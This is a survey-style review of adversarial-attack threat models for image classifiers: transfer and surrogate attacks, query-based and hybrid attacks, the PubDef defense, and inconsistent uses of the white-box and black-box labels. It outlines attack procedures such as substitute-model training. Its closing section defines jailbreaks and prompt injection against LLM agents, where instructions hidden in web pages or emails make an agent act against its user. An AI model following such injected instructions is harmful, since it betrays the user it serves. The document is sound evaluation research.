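Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested transfer by an attacker with full access to a single surrogate but no access to the target's weights, gradients or outputs. They used 500 ImageNet images that every model in the comparison classified correctly, so ordinary mistakes didn't count as successes. When the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, projected gradient descent with a budget of 4/255 fooled it on every image. The same altered images fooled three other ordinary networks on 3.4%, 1.4% and 3.6% of attempts.

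The attack is white-box toward the ResNet-50 and black-box toward the other three. Calling it only "white-box" suggests that the gradients came from the models under attack, which makes the other three look extremely robust. If a report instead uses only "black-box", it leaves out the surrogate, which largely determines the result. Authors disagree about what to call the combination, but any name is clear enough if the report states both kinds of access.

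A surrogate can also give an attacker a lot of knowledge about the target that is easy to overlook. Suya and colleagues classify a downloaded model by the data it was trained on, because an attacker who uses a model trained on the target's dataset benefits from that dataset without having it.

The surrogate may even share a component with the target. Wang and colleagues also studied purifiers, which try to clean perturbations out of an image before a classifier sees it. They computed attacks through one purifier and tested them on systems with other purifiers, including filters, JPEG compression and diffusion models. The attacks succeeded on 80.4% of attempts on average, at a budget of 4/255. However, every system used the same ResNet-50 classifier, so the attacker had the target classifier's exact weights and lacked only its purifier. Wang and colleagues shared the classifier to isolate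 the purifier's effect, and they note that sharing it doesn't guarantee transfer, since attacks computed through weak purifiers did poorly against strong ones. The 80.4% still doesn't estimate how often an attacker with neither component would succeed.

### What makes an attack transfer

Transfer attacks work better when the surrogate and target models share training data. Suya and colleagues cite work in which transfer succeeded much less often once the two datasets no longer overlapped heavily. Most transfer attacks in their survey assume complete overlap. They found little research on attackers who have plenty of roughly similar images, such as photographs from the internet, although they consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice. Published success rates may therefore be higher than an attacker would achieve against a company whose training data is private.

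A shared architecture does not guarantee that attacks transfer well. Wang and colleagues tested seven attacks between two ResNet-50 networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Attacks computed on the ordinary network fooled the robust one on at most 2.2% of images, and attacks computed on the robust network fooled the ordinary one on at most 6.4%. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that adversarial images transfer better between models trained with the same strategy.

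The success of transfer attacks depends heavily on the perturbation budget. OPS, the best attack in the tests by Wang and colleagues, had an average success rate on other networks of 71.9% at 16/255, a common budget in transfer research, and 14.3% at 4/255. When it had to produce a specific wrong label, it succeeded on 11.7% of attempts at 16/255 and on almost none at 4/255. Wang and colleagues suspect that many successes at the large budget come from general damage to the image rather than from weaknesses that the models share. The size of the perturbation can't be the whole explanation, though, because projected gradient descent on the same surrogate succeeded only 6.2% of the time at 16/255.

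OPS does better because it tries not to overfit the surrogate. An attack that relies on one network's peculiarities will fail on a target that doesn't share them, so attackers look for perturbations that work under many conditions. There are two common ways to do this:

- **Surrogate ensembles.** The attacker averages the logits of several models and attacks the average, which favors changes that mislead most of them.
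- **Input augmentation.** The attacker computes gradients on altered copies of the image, for instance after random resizing and padding, or after mixing in part of another image.

Zheng and colleagues compared 30 transfer attacks. The best untargeted attack was SIA, which applies several different transformations to a single image. The best targeted attack used many variants of the surrogate, sampled from around its trained weights. Methods of this kind need extra training and therefore more computation. They also combined 15 of the attacks in 98 pairs. The strongest pair, SIA with an ensemble, succeeded on 78.5% of attempts on average in untargeted ℓ∞ tests.

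### Surrogates trained on the target's answers

If no suitable surrogate exists, the attacker can train one on labels from the target. The best-known method comes from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Two later papers, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) and *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), describe the procedure:

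1. Collect a small set of inputs and have the target label them.
2. Train the surrogate on these labels.
3. For each input, compute the surrogate's gradient for the label that the target gave. Move the input a small step along the signs of this gradient to create a new input.
4. Have the target label the new inputs, add them to the set, and train the surrogate again.
5. After a few rounds, run an ordinary gradient attack on the surrogate and submit the results to the target.

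The third step makes the queries more useful because it picks inputs along directions in which the surrogate's output is changing. If every input produces one new input, the set doubles each round, so 100 inputs grow to 3,200 after five rounds and require 3,200 queries. After that, the attacker can craft any number of adversarial images, querying the target only to submit them.

Papernot and colleagues tried this on classifiers they had set up under their own accounts with MetaMind, Amazon and Google, which misclassified 84.24%, 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial inputs, respectively. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, the task was recognizing handwritten digits, which is far easier than recognizing photographs, so the rates are weak evidence about modern image services. Only the surrogate has to be differentiable, so the method also works on targets that have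 no gradients, such as decision trees. For the same reason, masking a target's gradients does not protect it, and evaluators can use transfer attacks to check for masking.

Copying a more complicated model takes far more queries. Suya and colleagues report that this style of surrogate training fails on complex image classification. They mention a newer extraction method that needs at least four million queries for CIFAR-10 models.

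A transfer attack can involve no contact with the target before the final submission, or it can first send the target thousands of queries to collect labels for building the surrogate. A report should give the number of queries used to build the surrogate separately from the number used per attacked image.

### Hybrid attacks and equal knowledge

Hybrid attacks use a surrogate and also query the target on the image under attack. Some use the surrogate to find a starting point or promising search directions for a query-based attack. Others use the target's outputs to improve the surrogate. BASES, for example, attacks an ensemble of surrogates and uses the target's scores to adjust each one's weight.

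Comparisons between hybrids and other attacks can easily be unfair. ODS-RGF is a score-based attack that uses surrogates to choose the directions in which it estimates the target's gradient. The paper that introduced it showed that it needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which used no surrogates. To find out what an attacker could do with Square Attack and the same four surrogates, Suya and colleagues built a simple hybrid. It computes adversarial images on the surrogates, submits them to the target, and runs Square Attack only on the images that fail to transfer.

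| Attack | Uses the four surrogates? | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries as Square Attack, but more than ten times as many as the hybrid. Its original advantage came simply from having surrogates, and it used them less effectively than a very basic method did. Researchers should therefore compare a new attack with the best attack someone with the same knowledge could build from existing parts, even if nobody has published that combination.

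The average of 117 queries may be far from what a typical image needs. Suppose 95% of the surrogates' images fool the target with one query each, and Square Attack needs its usual 2,317 queries for each of the rest. The average would also be about 117, though hardly any image would need close to that many. A defender who blocks users after 100 queries would stop few of these attacks.

### Equal running time

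Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after the same number of iterations, often 10 for untargeted attacks. Suya and colleagues argue that attackers care only about their success rate within the time and hardware they have, not about iterations. To see whether this changes the rankings, they ran 11 attacks on 100 ImageNet images with a perturbation limit of 16/255, using an ensemble of four surrogates. They compared the targeted attacks at 100 iterations each, and also at 30 minutes each per batch of five images.

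Against a DenseNet-201, the SMI-FGSM attack did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM for the same number of iterations. But MIDI-FGSM ran almost twice as fast, and it did better when both had equal time. Its success rate was under 20% at 40 iterations, which Suya and colleagues took as the usual setting for targeted attacks, and rose to nearly 80% with enough iterations. That longer run still took less time than 40 iterations of a third attack, Admix-FGSM.

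With only 100 images, a gap of a few points between two attacks could be due to chance, but a rise of 60 points is too large for that. Running time also has a drawback as a standard because, as Suya and colleagues acknowledge, it depends on the hardware and the code. Researchers could report both time and iterations, and run each attack until its success rate levels off.

A real attacker can't easily tell when that happens. The attacks in this experiment fooled the surrogates on every image almost immediately, but their success against the target kept growing long afterwards. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, success peaked after about ten iterations, even though the loss on the surrogates kept rising. An evaluator can stop at the best iteration by measuring success on the target. An attacker who can't query the target can't do this, so the success rate at that iteration somewhat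 overstates what they would achieve.

### Black-box attacks on robust ImageNet models

Researchers have mostly developed black-box attacks against ordinary models. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested whether the attacks also work on models trained to resist adversarial examples. They followed RobustBench's protocol, with 5,000 ImageNet images, untargeted attacks and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Their first experiment compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, using nine transfer attacks, two query-based attacks (Square and SignFlip) and two hybrids (BASES and TREMBA). All surrogates were ordinary models.

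Eleven of the 13 attacks fooled the ordinary network on more than 40% of images. TREMBA reached 89.56% and BASES 81.08%, but their success rates against the robust network were only 3.56% and 2.83%. Square was the most successful attack on the robust network, at about 16%. In a separate test, running the transfer attacks for five times as many iterations raised their success rates against the robust network by at most about three percentage points.

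The second experiment used nine robust models from RobustBench. The table gives the success rates of AutoAttack and four black-box attacks on five of them. GHOST is a pure transfer attack that varies the surrogate's skip connections.

| Target | AutoAttack | Square | TREMBA | BASES | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 20.58% | 4.06% | 2.36% | 1.21% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 16.05% | 3.56% | 2.83% | 1.69% |
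| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 15.09% | 3.22% | 2.35% | 1.49% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 8.9% | 1.34% | 1.38% | 0.63% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.25% | 1.26% | 0.49% |

Models that do better against AutoAttack generally do better against the other attacks too. This is expected for Square, which is part of the AutoAttack suite, but the transfer attack and the hybrids show the same broad pattern. The pattern doesn't hold for every comparison between models. GHOST did worse against the ResNet-18 than against the ResNet-50, even though the ResNet-50 is more robust against AutoAttack. Among the four very large models trained with the best recipe, differences in AutoAttack's success didn't predict the black-box results.

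One model departs from the pattern. It combines a robust network with an ordinary one, and AutoAttack fooled it on only 25.48% of images, the lowest rate of the nine. Yet several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled much weaker models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest that its ordinary network resembles the attackers' ordinary surrogates. AutoAttack's score is therefore a reasonable first guess at how a model will fare against black-box attacks, but it can't replace testing the model against them.

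The low success rates in these two experiments also depend on the surrogates. In a third experiment, Djilani and colleagues replaced the ordinary WideResNet-101-2 surrogate with an adversarially trained one of the same architecture, and added robust models to the hybrids' ensembles. Success rates against robust targets rose by about 6.4 percentage points on average. Against Swin-L, GHOST went from 0.53% to 8.16%, and BASES from 1.26% to 12.55%, almost half of AutoAttack's rate. The gain for BASES may not come from robustness alone, because its new ensemble included Swin-B, a smaller relative of the target, trained by the same team with the same recipe. GHOST's surrogate had a different architecture from Swin-L, so its gain is better evidence that matching robustness helps. Measurements on 1,000 images also support this, because robust targets' gradients agreed more with those of robust surrogates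 than with those of ordinary ones, even across very different architectures.

Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the robust surrogates did worse by an average of 35 points. This seems to conflict with *Defense That Attacks*, in which Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 models and found that perturbations from adversarially trained models transfer better than those from standard ones. Wang and colleagues also fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time with adversarial images from a robust Swin-B, but that test used a budget of 16/255, four times the one Djilani and colleagues used. The degree of robustness may also matter, since Djilani and colleagues chose extremely robust surrogates and say that mildly robust ones may behave differently. The advice to match the target's robustness is therefore well supported for robust targets at small budgets, but the best surrogate for an ordinary target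 is less certain.

### What a transfer result supports

A successful transfer attack is as conclusive as any other, but a failed one may only mean that the surrogate was a poor choice. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the tests by Wang and colleagues shows how large the difference can be:

| Where the attacker computed the gradients | Images that fooled the robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| An ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.4% |
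| Three other robust networks | 6.8% to 7.4% |
| The robust ResNet-50 itself | 32.2% |

All three rows are for projected gradient descent at 4/255. An evaluator who tried only the ordinary surrogate could truthfully report that 99.6% of the images survived a transfer attack, though an attacker with the weights would break close to a third of them or more. Better surrogates raised the success rate about eighteenfold with the same algorithm and target.

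The same problem affects defenses that researchers have tested only with the surrogate training of Papernot and colleagues. *Stochastic Substitute Training* notes that many papers used this training to show black-box robustness. Its own method, which it calls gray-box, trains the surrogate differently and succeeded 2 to 3.4 times as often against a randomized defense at the same level of distortion.

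Evaluators who report a failed transfer attack therefore have to name the surrogate, as in "99.6% of correctly classified images survived projected gradient descent computed on an ordinary ResNet-50, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255." This result doesn't justify saying "the model is robust to black-box attacks", because that claim also covers attackers with better surrogates and attackers who can query the target. Evaluators can make a failure more informative by training a surrogate as close to the target as possible, with the same data, architecture and defense but a different random initialization. If the attack fails even then, an outsider with a downloaded model will probably do no better with that algorithm.

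### PubDef: a claim about public surrogates only

Some designers accept that their model fails against a white-box attacker and claim robustness only to transfer attacks. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) propose such a defense in *PubDef*. They consider the white-box threat model unrealistic for many deployed systems and point out that adversarial training greatly reduces accuracy on ordinary images. They assume an attacker who has full access to every public model for the same task but can't train or fine-tune a network. The attacker may submit one or more finished images to the target but can't run a query-based attack.

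The set of public models is finite, so a defender can prepare for attacks computed on them. PubDef sorts these models into four groups: ordinary models, models trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, models trained against ℓ2 perturbations, and models trained against natural corruptions such as blur. The defender takes one model from each group, computes adversarial images on it with projected gradient descent, and trains a new model on these images together with the unaltered ones. Because the source models are fixed, the defender can compute the adversarial images once in advance. This takes roughly half the computation of ordinary adversarial training, where the defender has to keep computing new images as the model's weights change.

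Sitawarin and colleagues tested PubDef against 264 combinations of 11 attack algorithms and 24 public models, and reported its accuracy under the most successful combination. On CIFAR-10, PubDef had trained against only four of these combinations. The table also includes their results for Square Attack, which their threat model excludes.

| CIFAR-10 model | No attack | Best of 264 transfer attacks | Square, 100 queries | Square, 1,000 queries |
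|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 96.3% | 0.0% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 55.2% | 8.8% |

Against transfer attacks, PubDef is almost 20 points more accurate than adversarial training, and it loses almost no accuracy on unperturbed inputs. On ImageNet, its accuracy under the best transfer attack was about 63%, compared with 36% for adversarial training. Attacks generated from ensembles of public models did no better than attacks generated from the best single model. But projected gradient descent on PubDef itself reduces its accuracy to 0%.

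That 0% doesn't refute PubDef, because its designers never claimed white-box robustness and report the figure themselves. Their claim is narrow but legitimate, because it specifies the attacker and anyone could refute it with a better attack from a public model. Quoting 88.6% as PubDef's "robust accuracy" next to RobustBench scores would be misleading. Even within PubDef's own threat model, the figure is somewhat generous, because it is the accuracy under the single best combination, and an attacker allowed several submissions could try several combinations on each image.

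Real attackers may not respect these limits. Sitawarin and colleagues concede that PubDef is unsuitable if users receive the model, because those users can extract the weights. They propose layering defenses, which they compare to slices of Swiss cheese in their conference slides. Keeping the weights secret stops white-box attacks, monitoring or randomness stops attacks that rely on repeated queries, and PubDef defends against transfer attacks, which the other layers don't stop.

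Secret weights protect less than a secret key does. A defender can replace a leaked key and lose nothing, but a retrained PubDef model would probably make many of the same errors as the leaked one, so an attacker could use the leaked model as an excellent surrogate.

The evidence for the query layer is also limited. When Sitawarin and colleagues added random noise to each query, PubDef kept 79.8% accuracy after 1,000 queries of Square Attack, about one percentage point more than adversarial training with the same noise. The noise also lowered PubDef's accuracy on unattacked images to 88.9%, which removes much of its advantage on those images. As with other randomized defenses, an attack that averages over repeated queries might succeed more often than Square Attack.

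The assumption that attackers can't train a model is the most doubtful. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that a determined, well-financed attacker could collect data, pay people or use the target to label it, and train a private surrogate. They reply that for many tasks no suitable data is public, or the attack wouldn't be worth the effort. That may well be true of a bank's fraud detector, but their benchmarks can't test it, since anyone can download CIFAR-10 and the PubDef code and train a second PubDef model. None of the 24 surrogates was trained this way, and the results on matching surrogates suggest that such a model would be more dangerous than any of them. Attackers wouldn't even need to train one if an organization published a PubDef model for the same task. Under the threat model, every attacker would then have full access to it, and other defenders would have to test against it and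 perhaps retrain.

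## Where the boundary between white-box and black-box is disputed

PubDef's designers assume an attacker who can study public models but cannot query the target. Zhang and colleagues, in their survey, would call this attacker black-box, while Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, would call the same attacker grey-box. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues use "black-box" for attackers who do query the target, whom Zhang and colleagues call gray-box. PubDef's "black-box accuracy" is therefore 88.6% by Zhang and colleagues' definition, under the best transfer attack, but only 8.8% by Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues' definition, after 1,000 queries of Square Attack.

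### Four attackers under seven definitions

The differences show up most clearly when each definition has to classify the same attackers:

- The weights attacker has the complete deployed system, including the weights and any defense, but not the training data.
- The score attacker can query the system and see a confidence score for every class, but knows nothing else about the model.
- The surrogate attacker has the training data and knows the architecture, the defense and the training method. They have trained a surrogate in the same way but cannot query the target.
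- The unaware attacker has the classifier's exact weights but doesn't know that its owner has added a defense.

Five other sources define the labels in enough detail to compare with the two surveys. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) reviews ten years of research on attacks against machine learning, and *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) surveys the field from the defender's side. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Ge, Chau and colleagues, 2020) and *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) each propose a defense and define the attackers they test it against. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of NIST's taxonomy, written partly to give the field a standard terminology.

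If a source doesn't discuss one of the four attackers, the table gives the label that the source's wording implies, or a dash if no label clearly fits.

| Source | Weights | Scores | Surrogate | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and Roli | Gray | Black | Gray | Gray |
| *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* | White | Black | – | Gray |
| Ge and colleagues | White | Black | Translucent | – |
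| Meng and colleagues | White | Black | Black | Zero-knowledge |
| Guesmi and colleagues | – | Black | Gray | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gray | Gray | Black | Gray |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Gray | Black | Gray | Gray |

No attacker gets the same label from every source. The sources come closest to agreeing on the score attacker, whom six of the seven call black-box.

### Disputes that are mostly about names

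The sources disagree about how to classify an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data, because some of them require a white-box attacker to have the training data too. Vassilev and colleagues do, and they give this attacker as an example of gray-box. Their usage varies, however. In their section on white-box evasion attacks, they mention only the architecture and parameters, and their glossary doesn't define white-box, gray-box or black-box.

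Ge and colleagues accept that a white-box attacker may not know what data the target's owner used to train it. They argue that this hardly matters, because knowing every detail of the target is strictly more powerful for making adversarial examples than knowing how its owner trained it.

Ge and colleagues have the better case, because projected gradient descent uses the weights, the image and the correct label, but not the training data. The data might occasionally help, for instance in training a smooth replacement for a layer with useless gradients, but similar images would probably work as well. If a gradient attack cuts a model's accuracy to 40%, that figure means the same thing whether or not the attacker also had the training set. Under a strict reading of NIST's definition, however, running AutoAttack on a downloaded model would be a gray-box evaluation whenever the model's training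 data is private.

The dispute over queries is also about terminology. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they depart from the traditional labels. They do so because a query attacker gets information directly from the target, while a transfer attacker learns about it only through a surrogate. This reasoning fits a surrogate trained on unrelated images better than one trained on the target's own data. Their definition of gray-box covers attackers who know part of the dataset or the training strategy, which would include an attacker who trains a surrogate on the target's data. That attacker counts as black-box only because of their separate rule that transfer attacks are black-box.

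NIST's taxonomy has a similar conflict. Vassilev and colleagues list transfer as a black-box method, but they describe access to data distributed like the training set as a common gray-box assumption. A transfer attack that uses such data therefore fits both labels. They also treat query access as one of six attacker capabilities, separate from the attacker's knowledge, but define "black-box" as a level of knowledge and illustrate it with query access.

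Both surveys would agree on what happened in an experiment if the paper described it as "Square Attack with 1,000 score queries" or "projected gradient descent on an ordinary ResNet-50". The disagreement does harm only when a paper gives the label without such a description. Some researchers use "no-box" for attackers who cannot query the target. The term excludes queries but does not specify what data or surrogate the attacker has.

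### How much a surrogate attacker knows

The amount that a surrogate attacker knows about the target can change what a result proves. Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, put three very different attackers under "black-box":

- A non-adaptive attacker knows the distribution of the target's training data and trains a local model on samples from it.
- An adaptive attacker knows nothing about the training, but chooses inputs, has the target label them, and trains a surrogate on the answers.
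- A strict black-box attacker can collect inputs and outputs from the target but cannot choose the inputs. This is like a codebreaker who has some intercepted messages together with their plain text.

A defense could hold against the strict attacker because the collected pairs are too few to train a good surrogate, and still fail against the non-adaptive attacker, who has the training data. A paper that tests only the strict attacker and reports "black-box robustness" will mislead readers who assume the non-adaptive one.

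Ge and colleagues introduced the term "translucent-box" to distinguish attackers who train surrogate models from attackers who query the target. A translucent-box attacker knows the architecture, the defense, the training algorithm and the distribution of the training data, but not the weights. Ge and colleagues don't call this black-box because the attacker knows a good deal about the target, and because training surrogates is very different from sending large numbers of queries. They recommend testing every defense under both white-box and translucent-box attacks. They consider the translucent-box attacker realistic, especially in research, because published papers usually describe the architecture, training process, defense and dataset.

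The new term specifies what the attacker knows but not how much effort they make. In the standard test, an evaluator trains several models in the same way, computes adversarial images on each, and tries them on all the others. With five models and 100 images from each, the evaluator tests every model on the 400 images from the other four, for 2,000 trials in total. Ge and colleagues point out that this test measures the success rate of a naive attacker, who trains one surrogate and submits any image that fools it.

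They propose a more determined attacker with the same knowledge:

1. Train many surrogates and set some of them aside as validation models.
2. Compute images that fool several of the remaining surrogates at once.
3. Try these images on the validation models, and submit only those that fool a large enough share of them.

In their experiments, this significantly raised the transfer rate. A defense might therefore pass the standard test but fail against an attacker with no additional information, and both results would carry the label "translucent-box".

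### Whether the attacker knows about the defense

Names for the unaware attacker vary the most. Meng and colleagues call this attacker "zero-knowledge", even though it has the exact architecture and parameters of the undefended model. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) treats "zero-knowledge" and "black-box" as synonyms. *DAFAR* (2021), which proposes a detector, calls this attacker "gray-box" and makes it the main attacker in its experiments.

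Biggio and Roli use "zero-knowledge" in a second sense, for the ordinary query attacker, but they add that such an attacker always knows something. Anyone attacking a classifier of animal pictures knows that its training data were animal pictures. Someone attacking a malware detector has to know roughly which features it uses. If the detector analyzes how a program behaves when it runs, inserting code that never runs will not change the result, so the attacker will learn nothing from the queries.

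The meaning of "black-box" varies just as much. Meng and colleagues' black-box attacker knows that a defense is protecting the model. In *Divided We Fall*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025) define a black-box attacker as someone who knows neither the model nor that any defense is present. By that definition, someone who learns from a company's advertising that its model is defended is not a black-box attacker, even if they know nothing else about the model.

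Papers also change the definitions they borrow from one another. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defined a limited-knowledge attacker as one who knows the detection scheme and how its owner trained it, but doesn't have the trained detector. *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) attributes to them a limited-knowledge attacker who has the model's weights but doesn't know about the defense. It then tests its own defense against that attacker, which is a much easier test than the one Carlini and Wagner described.

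The dispute matters because an attacker who doesn't know about a defense won't try to get around it. *MagNet* (2017), a defense that combines detectors with a network that cleans up images, is an example. Its black-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its parameters, but not the parameters of the defense. According to Ge and colleagues, MagNet's designers tested it only with adversarial examples computed without knowledge of the defense. A later attack defeated it by adding detector evasion to the attack's optimization objective. A reader who took "robust to black-box attacks" to mean robust to an outsider sending queries would have misunderstood what the attacker had and lacked.

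The label "gray-box" can describe opposite kinds of knowledge. In *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023), the gray-box attacker knows how the defense works, along with the architecture and training data, and lacks only the secret key. DAFAR's gray-box attacker has the classifier's weights but doesn't know there is a defense. In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a gray-box attacker can query the model and knows its architecture. A defense that withstands one of these attackers may fail against either of the others.

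*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) avoids much of this confusion by using two scales. It applies "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" to knowledge of the classifier, and "perfect", "limited" and "zero" to knowledge of the detector. These scales accurately describe the unaware attacker as white-box toward the classifier with zero knowledge of the detector.

### Four axes in place of one label

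Suya and colleagues replace the single label "black-box" with four separate questions about the attacker:

- **Queries.** Can the attacker query the target before submitting the final image? Someone trying to get malware past a victim's scanner may have no way to test it on that scanner first.
- **Feedback.** Does each query return only the predicted label, the scores of the few most likely classes, or the scores of all classes?
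- **Quality of data.** How far does the attacker's own data overlap with the distribution of the target's training data? The possible answers are not at all, partly and completely. Partial overlap can be in the images, in the labels or in both.
- **Quantity of data.** Does the attacker start with enough data to train a useful model?

Suya and colleagues treat pretrained models as a sub-axis. They record the quantity of data as zero if an attacker downloads a surrogate and collects no images, but they judge the quality of the data by the surrogate's training data.

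Feedback matters only if the attacker can query, so the first two questions have four possible combined answers. With three levels of quality and two of quantity, that makes 24 cells. Suya and colleagues sorted 164 attacks from 2014 to 2023, all on image classifiers, into these cells, and 12 cells remained empty.

| Attacker's own data | No queries | Labels | Top scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
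| No overlap, too little to train on | Attacks | Attacks | One attack | Attacks |
| No overlap, plenty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Partial overlap, too little | Attacks | Empty | Empty | Attacks |
| Partial overlap, plenty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Complete overlap, too little | Attacks | Attacks | Empty | Attacks |
| Complete overlap, plenty | Attacks | Attacks | Empty | Attacks |

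Eight of the 12 empty cells are for attackers who have plenty of data that overlaps only partly or not at all with the target's, such as someone who uses ImageNet to attack an unknown medical image classifier. The column for top scores is also nearly empty.

The cell is empty because the survey found no attack designed to use unrelated photographs along with access to all the scores. Someone with a million such photographs and that access can still ignore the photographs and run Square Attack, so the empty cell doesn't mean that a model is safe from that attacker. Suya and colleagues also put attacks that use no data at all in the first row, so it includes more than its name suggests.

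The taxonomy also has gaps. It doesn't record whether the attacker knows the architecture or the defense, so Ge and colleagues' translucent-box attacker falls in the same cell as an attacker who has the same data and knows nothing else. It fits the unaware attacker badly too. Under Suya and colleagues' rules, the undefended classifier would probably count as a pretrained surrogate with complete overlap, which would put the unaware attacker in the same cell as anyone who downloads another model trained on the same dataset, even though having the exact classifier behind the defense is a much greater advantage. The number of queries isn't an axis either, though Suya and colleagues note that rate limits and cost often restrict it.

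### Why attackers don't form a single line

A better-informed attacker is certain to be at least as strong as another only if they have everything the other has. Attackers therefore form a partial order, in which some pairs are unranked, rather than the single scale from most to least dangerous that the terms white, gray and black suggest.

A good surrogate and query access to the target give an attacker different abilities. An attacker with only the surrogate can compute gradients that may transfer to the target but never sees how the target responds, while an attacker with only query access sees the responses but has no gradients to start from. With millions of queries, the second attacker might train a surrogate from those responses, so their relative strength also depends on the query budget.

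In the PubDef experiments, the ranking changed with the target. With 100 queries, Square Attack did less damage than the best transfer attack to an undefended model and to an adversarially trained one, but more damage to PubDef. With 1,000 queries, it also did slightly more damage than the transfer attack to the adversarially trained model. These results are for particular algorithms, but they make it hard to defend any fixed ranking of surrogates and queries, including the opposite rankings implied by the labels of Zhang and colleagues and of Guesmi and colleagues.

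Considering what attackers know about the defense creates more pairs of attackers that can't be ranked by knowledge. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) describes each attacker by whether they know the classifier's architecture and weights and the defense's strategy and parameters. If anyone with the weights also has the architecture, and anyone with the defense's parameters also knows its strategy, there are three levels of knowledge about the classifier and three about the defense. This gives nine possible attackers and 36 pairs. In nine of those pairs, one attacker knows more about the classifier and the other knows more about the defense, so neither ranks above the other.

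Meng and colleagues call their zero-knowledge attacker the weakest, reasoning that a defense which fails against this attacker will also fail against stronger, adaptive ones. That is true of their white-box attacker, who has the classifier's weights and also knows the defense. But a defense could fail against the zero-knowledge attacker and still withstand their black-box attacker, who knows that a defense exists but lacks the weights that the zero-knowledge attacker has.

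Comparing what attackers know can also fail to rank two attackers when one is clearly more dangerous in practice. The attacker with the weights lacks the surrogate attacker's training data, so neither knows everything the other does. But the surrogate attacker wants the data mainly to imitate the target, so an attacker who already has the target has little need for it.

Black-box attackers can't all be ranked from weakest to strongest, so an evaluator who wants to claim robustness to them in general can't just test the strongest one. Testing a surrogate attacker and a query attacker separately is better than testing only one, but it leaves out attackers who combine the two methods. A hybrid attacker is at least as strong as either and may need far fewer queries, as Suya and colleagues found when they added surrogates to Square Attack.

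### Two labels or a list of access

Using only two labels lets readers compare many papers quickly. RobustBench can rank models only because its maintainers assume the same attacker for every entry, and a leaderboard with a separate category for every combination of access would have few models in each. Suya and colleagues sort 164 attacks into a table of 24 cells, and half of the cells are empty. Dividing the table further by whether the attacker knows the architecture and whether they know the defense would make 96 cells. Some of the divisions also require judgment, such as deciding how much data counts as "sufficient".

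"White-box" also describes an attacker more fully than "black-box" does. If an attacker has the complete system, including the defense, further details about their knowledge make little difference to what the result proves. The label is therefore nearly enough on its own, provided that authors don't use it for an attacker who lacks part of the defense. "Black-box" doesn't specify whether the attacker has queries, scores, data, a surrogate or knowledge of the defense, and any of these can change the accuracy by tens of percentage points.

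*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, notes that researchers have used "black box" inconsistently and asks them to specify how much access they allow the attacker. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) describes "gray-box" as a wide spectrum and asks authors who use the term to state both what the attacker knows and what the attacker doesn't know.

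The labels are still worth keeping as headings, because whether the attacker has the target's own gradients makes a large and easily understood difference. A paper that uses "black-box" should follow it with a list of the attacker's access. One sentence is usually enough, such as "black-box, with up to 1,000 score queries, no surrogate, and knowledge of the defense's design but not its parameters". "Gray-box" is harder to justify even as a heading, since it can mean knowing the weights but not the defense, or the reverse.

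## How the labels carry over to language models

A language model returns text, so an attacker usually has no single correct label to change. Attackers have two main goals instead. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get the model to do something its developer wants it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, models that can act through tools such as a browser or a mailbox. "White-box" and "black-box" still describe whether the attacker has the weights, but they leave out more of the threat model than they do for image classifiers.

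### No perturbation budget, and a judge in place of a label

Image researchers can write the limit on an attacker's change to an image as ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Attackers of language models usually have no such limit. They may change the input as much as they like, as long as it remains text, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025). Some researchers require the text to read naturally or look harmless, but the field has no agreed measure of either. For prompt injection, the limit that matters is which part of the input the attacker controls. Someone who can only add a comment to a web page controls much less than a user who writes the whole conversation, so a result for one attacker doesn't apply to the other.

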